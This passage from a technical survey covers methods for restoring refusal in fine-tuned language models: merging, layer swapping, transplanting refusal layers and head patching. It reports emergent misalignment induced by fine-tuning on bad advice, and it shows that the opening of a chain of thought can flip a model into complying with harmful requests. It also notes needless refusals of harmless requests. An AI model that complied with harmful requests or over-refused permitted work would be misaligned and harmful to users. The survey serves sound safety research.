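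That vector is also the method's main limitation, because it came from an assistant that was nearly perfect on these tests. Thakkar and colleagues caution that a weaker assistant might give a smaller improvement. The method also failed on a mathematics expert, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, where merging reduced both safety and mathematical skill. Dropping half of each task vector with DARE reduced both losses but did not eliminate them. A coding expert from the same family became safer with little loss of skill.

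A safety vector can also come from a deliberately unsafe model. Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name RESTA. A developer trains a copy of the model on harmful answers, computes the task vector of that training and subtracts it from the specialist:

θ_merged = θ_tuned − α τ_harmful

This assumes that moving away from harmful answers restores refusal without affecting other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues found evidence that harmful and useful updates overlap, which gives reason to doubt this assumption, as does the next comparison.

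### Merging only some layers

*SafeMERGE* tries to limit the cost to task performance by changing only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. It blends those layers with safer ones and does not swap them outright. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a separate LoRA adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Between 500 and 1,000 examples worked best, and the same adapter can repair specialists in different fields.
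2. For each layer that the specialist's adapter changed, subtract the pretrained weights from the aligned ones to get V = W_aligned − W_pretrained. This difference stands for the layer's safety training.
3. Compute how closely the fine-tuning update ΔW_f follows V, using ρ = cos(ΔW_f, CΔW_f), where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ and ‖V‖ is the length of V.
4. If ρ is below a threshold, usually about 0.7, replace the update with αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe comes from the safety adapter. Good values of α lie between 0.6 and 0.9.

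The experiments used two Llama and two Qwen assistants of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each was fine-tuned separately on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions). All the repair methods in the table were applied to the same fine-tuned models and evaluated with the same tests, which makes this the best available comparison. The figures are averages over the eight combinations of model and task. Harmful answers are those that Llama Guard 3 flagged on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

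| Method | Task score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 60.7 | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 70.3 | 23.2% |
| Safety examples added to the training data | 70.3 | 12.0% |
| Harmful vector subtracted (RESTA) | 62.4 | 13.4% |
| Whole assistant added | 67.0 | 14.1% |
| Updates projected onto V (SafeLoRA) | 71.0 | 16.4% |
| Selected layers merged (*SafeMERGE*) | 71.0 | 8.9% |

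Subtracting a harmful vector erased most of what the model had learned in fine-tuning, while selective merging kept it and cut the rate of harmful answers below the original assistant's. Compared with no repair, adding safety examples to the training data made the model considerably safer and nearly as good at the task. A developer who still controls the training run may find that simpler.

The row for adding the whole assistant is not a fair test of interpolation. *SafeMERGE* gives the formula as θ_tuned + αθ_assistant, with α = 0.5. Taken literally, this makes the weights about one and a half times their normal size. *SafeMERGE* attributes the method to Farn and colleagues, but they use coefficients that sum to 1.

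The test in step 3 is a weaker guide to safety than it seems, because it measures whether an update lies along the main directions of the alignment change, not whether the update strengthens or weakens refusal. Reversing the sign of ΔW_f also reverses the sign of CΔW_f, so the angle between them and ρ stay the same. An update of −V would undo the layer's alignment completely, yet it gets the same score as an update of V. Ponkshe and colleagues' evidence against distinct safety subspaces points to a further problem, which is that the main directions also serve other abilities.

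The safety adapter probably accounts for much of the improvement. SafeLoRA, which applies the same test to the same V but has no such adapter, left almost twice as many harmful answers. Selecting which layers to merge seems mainly to preserve task accuracy, since merging more layers made the models safer but less accurate.

*SafeMERGE* offers some evidence for using its cosine test to choose which layers to merge. With that test, Llama 3.1 scored 78.5 per cent on GSM8K and 8.8 per cent of its answers were harmful. When layers were chosen by how far they had moved, regardless of direction, it scored 42.1 per cent and 17.4 per cent of its answers were harmful. Merging an equal number of randomly chosen layers would be a more direct check.

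The researchers also checked their measurements in two ways. First, they used a second classifier, ShieldGemma, which gave harm rates within about a percentage point of Llama Guard's in most cases. Second, to check for overfitting to the test prompts, they chose the threshold for one Llama model on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, which gave nearly the same threshold and similar scores. These checks make the measurements more trustworthy, but they don't cover jailbreaks or other unfamiliar prompts.

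Training a new safety adapter partly removes the limit that a weak assistant imposes. Llama 3.1's assistant answered 11.3 per cent of the DirectHarm requests harmfully, compared with 6.3 per cent for the version with the safety adapter. The repaired mathematics model could draw on this safer version, so it improved on the original assistant, answering 8.8 per cent harmfully.

### Keeping safety and task updates apart

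Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, select individual weights, which they call neurons. Their aim is to stop safety and task updates from colliding. The method takes its name from three steps:

1. Locate. Score every weight by the size of its value times the gradient of the loss, much as Wei and colleagues did: I(θ) = E|θ ⊙ ∇L(x)|. Do this for the pretrained model and for each specialist, using examples of the specialist's task, and keep the highest-scoring fraction in each.
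2. Elect. Keep only the weights that rank high in both the specialist and the pretrained model.
3. Disjoin. Discard every weight that more than one task has elected.

The merged model is then

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_i (m_i ⊙ τ_i)

where the mask m_i is 1 for the weights that task i keeps and 0 elsewhere. If refusal elects weights 1, 2 and 3 while mathematics elects 3 and 4, weight 3 returns to its pretrained value and neither task gets its update there.

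The Mistral 7B experiment shows the downside of the third step. Lower scores are better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure attack success, and higher scores are better on GSM8K.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 54.8% | 53.1% | 50.2% |
| Mathematics specialist | 46.0% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| Task vectors added | 55.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% |
| TIES | 62.0% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
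| LED-Merging without step 3 | 63.0% | 85.3% | 72.9% |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 24.2% | 50.3% |

The full method made the merge much safer than either parent, but its GSM8K score was practically the same as the assistant's, so it kept almost none of the mathematics specialist's gain on that test. Without the third step, the merge kept most of that gain but lost the safety.

Ma and colleagues found a large overlap between the top 20 per cent of weights for safety and the top 20 per cent for mathematics or code, especially in attention layers. This may explain why the third step, which they present as resolving a conflict, does so much damage, since discarding the shared weights removes much of what each task needs.

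The paper states that the method preserves 95 per cent of task performance and gives as an example a Llama 3 merge of an assistant, a mathematics model and a coding model, which scored 52.4 per cent on GSM8K. Alone, the assistant scored 81.1 per cent and the mathematics model 79.0, so the merge kept about two thirds of either model's score. The other merging methods tested did little better, with no valid score above 60 per cent.

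LED-Merging worked much better for code. Merging the Llama assistant with the coding specialist produced a model with an attack success rate of 14.8 per cent on HarmBench, compared with 21.5 per cent for the assistant and 61.3 per cent for the specialist. The merged model also solved 47.2 per cent of a set of basic programming problems, while the specialist solved 33.6 per cent.

A merged model that seems safer than both parents may be broken. Ma and colleagues marked several competing merges as invalid for this reason, including one that repeated its system prompt instead of answering. Their own Mistral merge still solved half of the mathematics problems, so it was not broken in that way, but it may have become more reluctant to answer in general.

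### Models that reason before they answer

In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged safety specialists with models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. They found that these reasoning models had smaller gradients than ordinary assistants. When they added only the 10 per cent of the reasoning update with the smallest gradients to Qwen2.5 7B, the model scored 83.2 on GSM8K. Adding the 10 per cent with the largest gradients made the model collapse.

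Their method therefore selects weights by opposite rules. It takes the 5 per cent of the safety specialist's weights with the largest gradients and the 5 per cent of the reasoning model's weights with the smallest:

N_safety = TopK(E|∇L_safety|), N_reasoning = BottomK(E|∇L_reasoning|)

As in LED-Merging, the method then discards any weight that appears in both sets and adds the remaining updates to the base. The main safety experiment merged Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which had been given extra safety training, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students.

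| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety specialist | 69.4% | 74.0% | 13.3% | 8% |
| Reasoning model | 87.2% | 86.2% | 60.0% | 46% |
| Linear merge | 50.4% | 43.8% | 0.0% | 31% |
| TIES | 0.8% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 2% |
| LED-Merging | 72.5% | 60.6% | 10.0% | 36% |
| ReasonAny | 86.3% | 69.4% | 33.3% | 8% |

ReasonAny was as safe as the safety specialist and much safer than the other merges. Yang, Qian and colleagues report that it kept 98.9 per cent of the reasoning model's ability, but that figure is only for GSM8K. On AIME, the merge kept less than half of the reasoning model's advantage over the safety specialist, and on MATH-500 it scored below both parents. LED-Merging's attack success rate was close to the reasoning model's high rate, so its results with ordinary specialists did not hold here.

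TIES's output had collapsed, so its apparent safety advantage over ReasonAny is unreliable. Yang, Qian and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 2,420 for TIES and 9.3 for ReasonAny. ReasonAny's result on a second harm test is less clear, because the paper gives its score as 1.19 in one place and 0.84 in another. The safety specialist scored 1.18 on that test, where lower is safer.

How the parent models were trained may explain some of the damage from ordinary merging. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that the distilled reasoning model was trained from Qwen2.5-Math 7B. MergeAlign failed on this base model, whose extra mathematical pretraining probably put it further from the general assistant than an ordinary model from the same family would be.

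Whether a merged model still refuses may also depend on the chain of thought it happens to write. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. In all four reasoning models they studied, answers from the same chain agreed with one another more than answers from different chains did, so the chain affects the decision to refuse.

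In a distilled Llama model, the first sentence of the chain of thought sometimes determined whether the model complied with a harmful request. When asked about identity theft, the model complied almost every time if the chain opened with an attempt to work out how someone might commit the crime, and refused every time if it opened with the remark that someone was asking how to commit it. The same openings had similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning parent in the ReasonAny experiment.

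A merge could therefore lose refusals just by changing how the model tends to begin its reasoning. ReasonAny's low attack success rate suggests that this did not happen often, and its score on SafeChain, a safety test for reasoning models, was close to the specialist's. But neither score measures whether the merged model declines a harmful request at once, as the specialist would, or reasons about it first. Sampling several reasoning chains for each prompt would test this more reliably.

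Safety and ability are also harder to separate in reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that makes a model more likely to refuse, reasoning scores typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent of their original level. In ordinary chat models, removing it does little harm to other abilities. Yang, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reasoning and domain skills use separate sets of weights, and that overlap could cause interference.

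### Refusing harmless requests

None of these merging experiments reports how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests. *SafeMERGE* comes closest, showing that general knowledge and instruction following stayed within about half a point of the fine-tuned models' scores, but those tests contain few harmless questions that look dangerous. The merges of preference-trained Llama models described earlier were about equally safe but differed greatly in how often they refused harmless requests, so the repairs here could have caused many needless refusals that went unreported.

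Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, did measure this cost for a safety vector. They trained two copies of an assistant on the same harmful prompts, one with refusals (θ⁺) and one with compliant openings (θ⁻), and added the difference to the original:

θ_new = θ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

They trained only the MLP weights that most affected refusal, which made up less than 5 per cent of the model. They compared methods at similar rates of harmful refusal, so that no method could appear better just by refusing more of everything.

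For crime-related prompts, the edit raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal of harmful requests from 42.2 to 83.6 per cent, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 1.2 to 2.6 per cent. With a vector trained on the same kind of weights but without the selection, the model refused 86.0 per cent of harmful requests and 15.4 per cent of harmless ones. The selective vector's advantage did not extend to sexual content, where the model refused about 64 per cent of harmful requests with either vector, but refused more harmless requests with the selective one (7.2 per cent against 3.8).

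The crime vector also strengthened the model against jailbreaks, raising refusal on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, from 32.0 to 83.8 per cent. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and instruction following changed by about one point. However, Kasliwal and colleagues applied the vector to ordinary assistants, so it has not yet been shown to repair a specialist model whose refusals have already weakened.

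### What each method requires

| Method | Models needed besides the specialist | Safety data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | The assistant it came from | None for the merge | Weight arithmetic |
| MergeAlign | Pretrained model and an assistant | None for the merge | 3 to 4 minutes on one graphics processor |
| SafeMERGE | Pretrained model, assistant and safety adapter | 500 to 1,000 examples | One short training run, then weight arithmetic |
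| LED-Merging | Pretrained model and a safety-trained sibling | Examples for scoring weights | Gradients for every model |
| ReasonAny | Pretrained model and a safety-trained sibling | Examples for scoring weights | Gradients for both parents |

No experiment has compared all five methods on the same models, so their scores can't be used to rank them overall. In direct comparisons, SafeMERGE did better than subtracting a harmful vector, and ReasonAny did better than LED-Merging when one parent was a reasoning model.

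If a specialist model began as an assistant, interpolating between the two is the obvious first thing to try, because the developer already has both sets of weights and can produce all nine of Farn's mixtures without further training. The developer should choose among the mixtures by testing them on harmful and harmless prompts as well as on the task. If even the mixtures closest to the assistant answer too many harmful requests, the assistant itself is probably not safe enough to serve as the reference, and a separately trained safety adapter is more likely to help than another value of λ.

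## Splicing layers and modules from one model into another

Most of the repairs described so far blend two sets of weights, which dilutes both. Splicing avoids this by copying layers or modules intact, but each copied part then takes its input from a different model's layers.

### Why a copied layer can still work

A transformer layer computes an addition to the activations it receives and passes on the sum. Suppose a developer copies one layer from a donor model D into a host model H. In the donor the layer received activations h_D, and in the host it receives h_H. If f_D is the layer's addition, then in the host

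f_D(h_H) ≈ f_D(h_D) + J(h_H − h_D)

where J is the matrix of rates at which the layer's output changes with its input. The first term is what the layer computed in the donor, and the second is the error from unfamiliar input. Between siblings with little fine-tuning the error is small, because the earlier layers of both models do nearly the same thing. It tends to grow with depth and with longer training. Unrelated models need a trained translation layer at the join.

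### Layer swapping

Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues introduced the method in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*. They wanted a model that could do mathematics in languages with almost no mathematical training data. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B as either mathematics specialists, using English word problems, or language specialists, using general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese.

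They then checked which weights had changed. Language training had mainly changed attention weights in the first and last few layers. Mathematics training had left the first 16 of the 32 layers largely unchanged. When the researchers reset the first five and last two layers of a mathematics specialist to their original values, it kept its gains, so those layers could be taken from the language specialist instead.

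With the L layers numbered from 0, the algorithm builds each layer ℓ by one of three rules:

- if ℓ < b or ℓ ≥ L − u, copy the layer from the language specialist;
- if b + t_b ≤ ℓ < L − u − t_u, copy it from the mathematics specialist;
- otherwise, average the two.

Here b and u are the numbers of bottom and top layers to swap, and t_b and t_u are the widths of the transition zones. Swapping anywhere from three to five bottom layers and up to two top layers worked about equally well. For the embeddings and output weights, which belong to no layer, averaging the two models' values worked best.

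On Swahili mathematics problems, the swapped models averaged 32.4 per cent, compared with 29.5 for the mathematics specialists and 32.1 for models trained on both datasets. In Japanese, the swapped models averaged 38.5 per cent, below the mathematics specialists' 42.7. The approximation above would also explain why the transition zones had no clear benefit. Bandarkar and colleagues expect the zones to matter after longer training or with higher learning rates, but they did not test this.

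They also expected that freezing the unwanted layers before training would work at least as well as swapping them afterwards. But a follow-up, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025), found that training all the weights and then discarding some of the changes worked better than training with those weights frozen. The paper suggests this is because training every weight is more robust and the two specialists' task vectors combine almost linearly. Neither result concerns refusal.

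### Copying refusal into an unaligned model

Zong and colleagues used splicing to locate the effects of refusal training in the weights. One donor was RealSafe-R1-7B, made by training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 15,000 safety examples. The other was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on a safety dataset. The table shows how many of 30 harmful prompts the host refused after each transplant. As before, the donor had refused all of these prompts and the original host had answered them.

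| Part copied | Qwen, TwinPrompt | Qwen, SGXSTest | Qwen, AdvBench | Llama, TwinPrompt | Llama, SGXSTest | Llama, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First half | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
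| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |

In every column, copying the MLP weights restored far more refusals than copying the attention weights. This is useful for choosing what to copy, but it is weaker evidence that MLP weights are special, because there are many more of them (about four times as many as attention weights in Llama 3.1 8B). Zong and colleagues did not compare equal numbers of weights.

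Next they divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. They report that refusal is concentrated in layers 8 to 11, because a search that added one block at a time picked that block first in all six combinations of model and test. But the block led by only one refusal in four of the six cases, and in the other two it tied and won on a secondary criterion. In a larger test with 100 prompts on the Qwen pair, it restored 13 refusals and the next best block restored 11. Copying the first half of that network, which includes layers 8 to 11, restored only 24 refusals, while copying the second half restored 44. These numbers fit a broad spread with a slight peak better than a single location.

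The Llama results show that single-block tests can understate the blocks' combined effect. The eight blocks restored three TwinPrompt refusals in total when copied one at a time, but 21 when copied together. A threshold would produce this pattern. If a prompt has a refusal margin of −4 and each block adds 1, no single block produces a refusal, but five together do. The Llama pair may also differ by more than safety training. Zong and colleagues describe the donor as trained from the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B but list the host only as Llama 3.1 8B. If the host was the pretrained model, the transplants also carried Meta's general assistant training.

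Adding more safe blocks did not always help. In the 100-prompt test, the search gave 13, 29, 42, 52, 54, 64 and finally 61 refusals, so the last block seemed to reduce refusals. Refusals also fell at some step in five of the six smaller searches, with the largest drop from 24 to 19 out of 30. Zong and colleagues conclude that the blocks interact, and that a subset can work better than the full set.

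Some of these falls are probably due to chance, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness. Once all seven Qwen blocks are in place, the hybrid is the same model whatever order they went in, yet it wrongly refused three of 30 harmless OR-Bench prompts under two of the orders and six under the third. The search also tends to select lucky scores, since it keeps the best of several candidates at every step except the last, where only one block remains. Repeating the full and six-block transplants several times would show whether the last block really does harm.

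The only drawback Zong and colleagues measured was false refusal. Copying layers 8 to 11 alone caused one false refusal on 100 harmless prompts, compared with 33 from copying all the MLP weights. The Llama hybrid looked more precise, with no false refusals on TwinPrompt, but only five harmless prompts were available for that test. On SGXSTest it wrongly refused three of 18. Zong and colleagues did not test any of the hybrids on knowledge, mathematics or coding, so the effect on ability is unknown.

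### English safety training for other languages

Most safety data are in English, and a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with it in Bengali. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) tried to transfer English refusal training to language specialists for Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They trained each language specialist on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions and one safety specialist on 2,000 English examples.

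Their method chooses layers by a rule and needs no fixed plan. For each layer ℓ and each specialist, it measures the size of the change relative to the base weights, then divides by the total over all layers:

n_ℓ = ‖ΔW_ℓ‖ / ‖W_ℓ,base‖

p_ℓ = n_ℓ / Σ_k n_k

The method takes each layer from the specialist with the larger share p_ℓ. If the shares differ by 0.001 or less, it averages the two layers instead. A second version applies the same rule to attention and MLP modules separately.

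Dividing by the total cancels out the overall length of each update, so the rule, unlike TIES, does not favour the specialist with the longer task vector. With 32 layers the average share is about 0.031, so most choices depend on a small difference. The rule also assumes that the layers that changed most matter most, which may not be true.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first four columns give the percentage of answers that the classifier Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. The last two give average scores in the same languages on BELEBELE, a reading test, and MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems. The published reading average for the original assistant does not match its four language scores, so the table uses an average recalculated from those scores.

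| Model | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 36.1 | 36.6 | 14.7 | 42.8 | 55.1 | 51.5 |
| Language specialist | 54.8 | 36.9 | 17.8 | 41.8 | 56.3 | 48.8 |
| English safety specialist | 12.4 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 24.9 | 54.2 | 48.7 |
| Joint training | 35.9 | 22.2 | 12.7 | 33.3 | 55.5 | 46.6 |
| TIES | 41.0 | 19.7 | 11.4 | 25.4 | 55.6 | 46.3 |
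| Fixed layer swap | 21.7 | 23.2 | 14.9 | 25.2 | 56.3 | 49.6 |
| Layers chosen by rule | 11.8 | 24.8 | 13.6 | 24.5 | 56.2 | 50.2 |
| Modules chosen by rule | 15.6 | 22.3 | 13.1 | 26.4 | 55.8 | 50.7 |

Averaged over the four languages, the rule for layers gave 18.7 per cent unsafe answers, against 21.2 for a fixed swap and 24.4 for TIES. The advantage over TIES comes from Korean; in the other three languages, TIES averaged 18.8 per cent and the rule 21.0. Korean was also the only language in which specialist training had done much damage, probably because Shin and Hwang used a learning rate for Korean six to ten times as high as for the others. This suggests that layer swapping helps most when the language specialist has lost a lot of its safety, but the evidence comes from only one language.

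On Qwen3 8B, an average of 32.3 per cent of the language specialists' answers were unsafe. Both the fixed swap and the layer rule lowered this to 21.5 per cent. The original assistant's rate was 22.2 per cent, so swapping essentially restored the original level of safety and improved on it only slightly.

These experiments are a poor test of the trade-off between safety and language ability because the language training added so little ability. The Llama language specialists scored about one point higher than the original assistant in reading and nearly three points lower in mathematics. The English safety specialist almost matched them on both tests and was much safer. Compared with using that safety specialist alone, the layer rule scored about two points higher in reading and one and a half points higher in mathematics, but nearly three points lower in safety. A much harder test of the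 method would use a specialist that had learned a language the base model barely knew.

The Swahili figures are especially uncertain. Qwen3Guard classified 13.6 per cent of the layer-rule model's Swahili answers as unsafe, while Gemma 3 27B classified 48.8 per cent as unsafe. Human annotators who read Korean translations of 50 Swahili answers agreed with Qwen3Guard's labels 70 per cent of the time and with Gemma's 64 per cent of the time. For Korean, they agreed with Qwen3Guard's label on every answer.

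### The Chimera models

Splicing also works on much larger models. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) combined two related 671-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, R1 and V3-0324. R1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers, while V3-0324 answers more directly. Both are mixture-of-experts models. In most layers, a small router sends each token to 8 of 256 "routed experts", which are separate MLPs, and a shared expert processes every token.

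The spliced model, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, takes its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324, including attention, the shared experts and the routers. It matched R1's reasoning roughly on the first benchmarks and used about 40 per cent fewer output tokens. Klagges and colleagues infer that R1's reasoning ability depends mainly on its routed experts. The shorter answers evidently result from the V3-0324 parts.

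The routed experts make up about 97 per cent of the weights in this architecture, so they probably account for most of R1's ability. Replacing the other 3 per cent greatly shortened the output, which is more surprising. Klagges and colleagues do not report the opposite hybrid, with V3-0324's experts and R1's other parts, which would show how much of the reasoning those parts supply.

Later results were less favourable. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera* page, the first Chimera scored 58.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 49.6 for V3-0324 and 70.0 for R1. On this test, R1's experts gave the Chimera less than half of R1's advantage over V3-0324.

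Klagges and colleagues also averaged the two parents at various mixing weights. Every merge they tried worked, and benchmark scores rose gradually with R1's share, but one behaviour switched abruptly. The researchers started each answer with the marker that opens R1's reasoning section, then counted how often the model wrote the closing marker. Merges with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually wrote it, and those with a smaller share generally did not. The switch came at about the same share when the researchers merged only the routed experts. Output length also rose steeply near the midpoint.

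The closing marker is a single token, like the first word of a refusal, so refusal in a model this large might switch on or off within a similarly narrow range of mixing weights. Nobody has published a test of this.

*Assembly of Experts* contains no safety benchmark, although one hosting service was already processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day with the Chimera by late May 2025. The *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* model card from TNG, the German consultancy that built the model, gives no safety results either. TNG refers users to guidelines that Microsoft wrote for its own version of R1.

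The successor, R1T2, adds an updated R1 as a third parent. TNG's (2025) impression is that it is "generally well-behaved". The Hugging Face page also gives two outside measurements. R1T2 had a hallucination rate of 5.5 per cent on a test by the company Vectara, lower than its three parents' 7.7, 8.0 and 14.3 per cent. On SpeechMap, an open project that tests how models respond to requests to write contentious speech, it was "significantly more reserved" than the first Chimera but less so than the updated R1. Those requests are mostly about political or social controversy, so the result is weak evidence of whether R1T2 would refuse to help with a weapon.

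### Replacing a head's output

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, by Haseeb and Tahir, takes a different approach to finding the parts of a model that carry a behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which made all three versions broadly misaligned. For each version they computed a misalignment direction, the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers to the same 50 prompts.

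To rank attention heads, they ran the original model, replaced one head's contribution at a time with the misaligned model's, and measured how far the activations at layer 23 turned towards that direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. They then did the reverse, replacing the contributions of a misaligned model's top five heads with the original model's while the misaligned model generated text. As a control, they replaced ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

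| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The financial and sports models lost about three quarters of their misalignment, and the share of coherent answers did not fall. The medical result is weaker, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 20 points for the advantage over random heads. All the rates come from nine prompts with 16 answers each. The models' scores on 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one question, but this is a very small test of ability.

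The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir put the heads' contributions from one misaligned model into another, which recovered between 59 and 119 per cent of the heads' effect on the second model's preference for misaligned answers.

None of this involved copying weights, and the difference matters. Treat a head as a single matrix W acting on an input x, and let F stand for the fine-tuned model and B for the original. The fine-tuned head contributes W_F x_F. The two interventions change this to

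- replaced output: W_B x_B
- copied weights: W_B x_F

Replacing the output also removes all the changes from earlier layers that reached the head through x_F, which copying the weights leaves in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that W_B = 1, W_F = 1.1, x_B = 1 and x_F = 3. The fine-tuned head contributes 3.3. Replacing its output reduces this to 1, but copying the original weights reduces it only to 3, because nearly all the change came from earlier layers.

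Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method does not isolate the weight changes responsible for misalignment. A developer who copied the five original heads into a misaligned model might therefore see much less improvement. Their method is also awkward to deploy, because the original model must run alongside the misaligned one to supply the replacement outputs.

Evidence from instruction following makes this a serious possibility. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared the two interventions on that behaviour. They copied the weights of one head or MLP neuron at a time from an instruction-tuned model into its base, then measured how much of an internal "follow the instruction" direction this restored. The parts whose weights restored it were mostly in early layers. Heads in the middle layers mattered mainly because they gathered and passed on signals from earlier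 layers. The heads that Haseeb and Tahir selected were in layers 17 to 22 of 36, so they could play the same role for misalignment.

### What a successful transplant proves

If copying a part into a host model makes the host refuse, the part is sufficient for those refusals in that host, though other parts may also be able to produce them. The reverse experiment tests whether the part is necessary, by replacing the safe model's version with the unsafe model's and checking whether refusals disappear.

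A study of factual knowledge shows that fine-tuned weights can be sufficient at one position in a text without being necessary there. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on facts about invented films, then swapped the fine-tuned weights into the original model only while it processed chosen words. Some models could name an actor's co-star when the fine-tuned weights processed only the actor's name. Some could also do so when those weights processed only the last word before the answer. In cases where either position was enough, neither was necessary. Using the fine-tuned weights everywhere except at those two positions reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the two positions together were necessary. They were also nearly sufficient.

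Zong and colleagues' data include a rough version of the reverse test, in which the donor receives the host's MLP weights. Apart from small components such as embeddings, that model is the same as the host with the donor's attention weights, which refused only 8 of the 100 prompts that the donor refused. The MLP changes were therefore close to necessary in this pair. They were not sufficient for every refusal, since copying them alone restored 61. Even if those 61 refusals did not overlap with the 8, together they would cover only 69 prompts, so at least 31 refusals must have needed attention and MLP changes together, or one of the small components that neither transplant included.

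The host model also supplies much of the ability that a transplant appears to add. Zong and colleagues put safe weights into a model that could already read a request, write fluent prose and perhaps recognise harm. Their transplants show where two sibling models differ, and that difference may be only the last step, from recognising a harmful request to declining it. The same weights could fail in a specialist model whose training had changed the activations they receive. Testing this would require transplanting the weights into a medical or coding sibling and scoring the result on harmful requests, harmless requests and the specialist's own task.

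## Stitching separately trained models through a translation layer

Models fine-tuned from the same base model can usually exchange layers directly, but joining a Mistral model to a Llama model requires stitching, in which a small trained map translates one model's activations for the other. A stitched model can refuse harmful requests only if the map preserves the signals that the later layers use to recognise those requests.

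### The stitching penalty and CKA

As in the opening section, let network B supply the early layers, network A the late ones and s the map between them. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty at layer ℓ as

penalty = min over s in S of L( A_{>ℓ}( s( B_{≤ℓ}(x) ) ) ) − L(A)

where S is the set of simple maps that the researcher allows and L is the loss on a chosen task. A penalty of zero or less means that B's early layers serve A at least as well as A's own. Researchers find s by training it, so a high penalty can also mean that they trained it badly.

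Bansal and colleagues found that image classifiers differing only in their random starting weights could be stitched together at any layer with at most about 3 per cent extra error, although averaging the weights of such networks usually fails. They also improved a network trained on 10,000 images by replacing its early layers with those of a network trained on 25,000.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of activations without running either through the other model. If φ(x) and σ(x) are the two models' activations for input x, its linear form is

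CKA = ‖Cov(φ, σ)‖² / ( ‖Cov(φ)‖ · ‖Cov(σ)‖ )

where Cov is the covariance over test inputs and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if either set of activations is rotated as a block.

Two models can have low CKA at some layers and still have a small stitching penalty. Bansal and colleagues compared a classifier trained on labelled photographs with one that had learned its features without labels. CKA between them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, and the low values suggest quite different representations. The stitching penalty, however, never exceeded 3 per cent.

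One reason is that CKA gives weight to every direction that varies, whether or not later layers use it. If 1,000 coordinates of random noise are appended to 100 independent features, all with equal variance, CKA between the original and the padded version is √(100/1100), or 0.30, although a stitching map only has to drop the noise. The opposite error, a high score despite an important difference, matters more for refusal. Two models that share 99 of 100 such features have a CKA of 0.99, even if the one they do not share is the feature that marks a request as harmful.

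Like the loss barrier, the stitching penalty barely registers refusals if L is the loss on ordinary text.

Separately trained models probably resemble each other partly because they share training material. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small image and language models with controlled amounts of overlap. Similarity, measured by CKA, tended to rise with overlap in data and in tasks, and the two together had the strongest effect. Large language models share much of their web text, but their developers' safety data may overlap far less.

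### From classifiers to whole language models

It is possible to stitch without training a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

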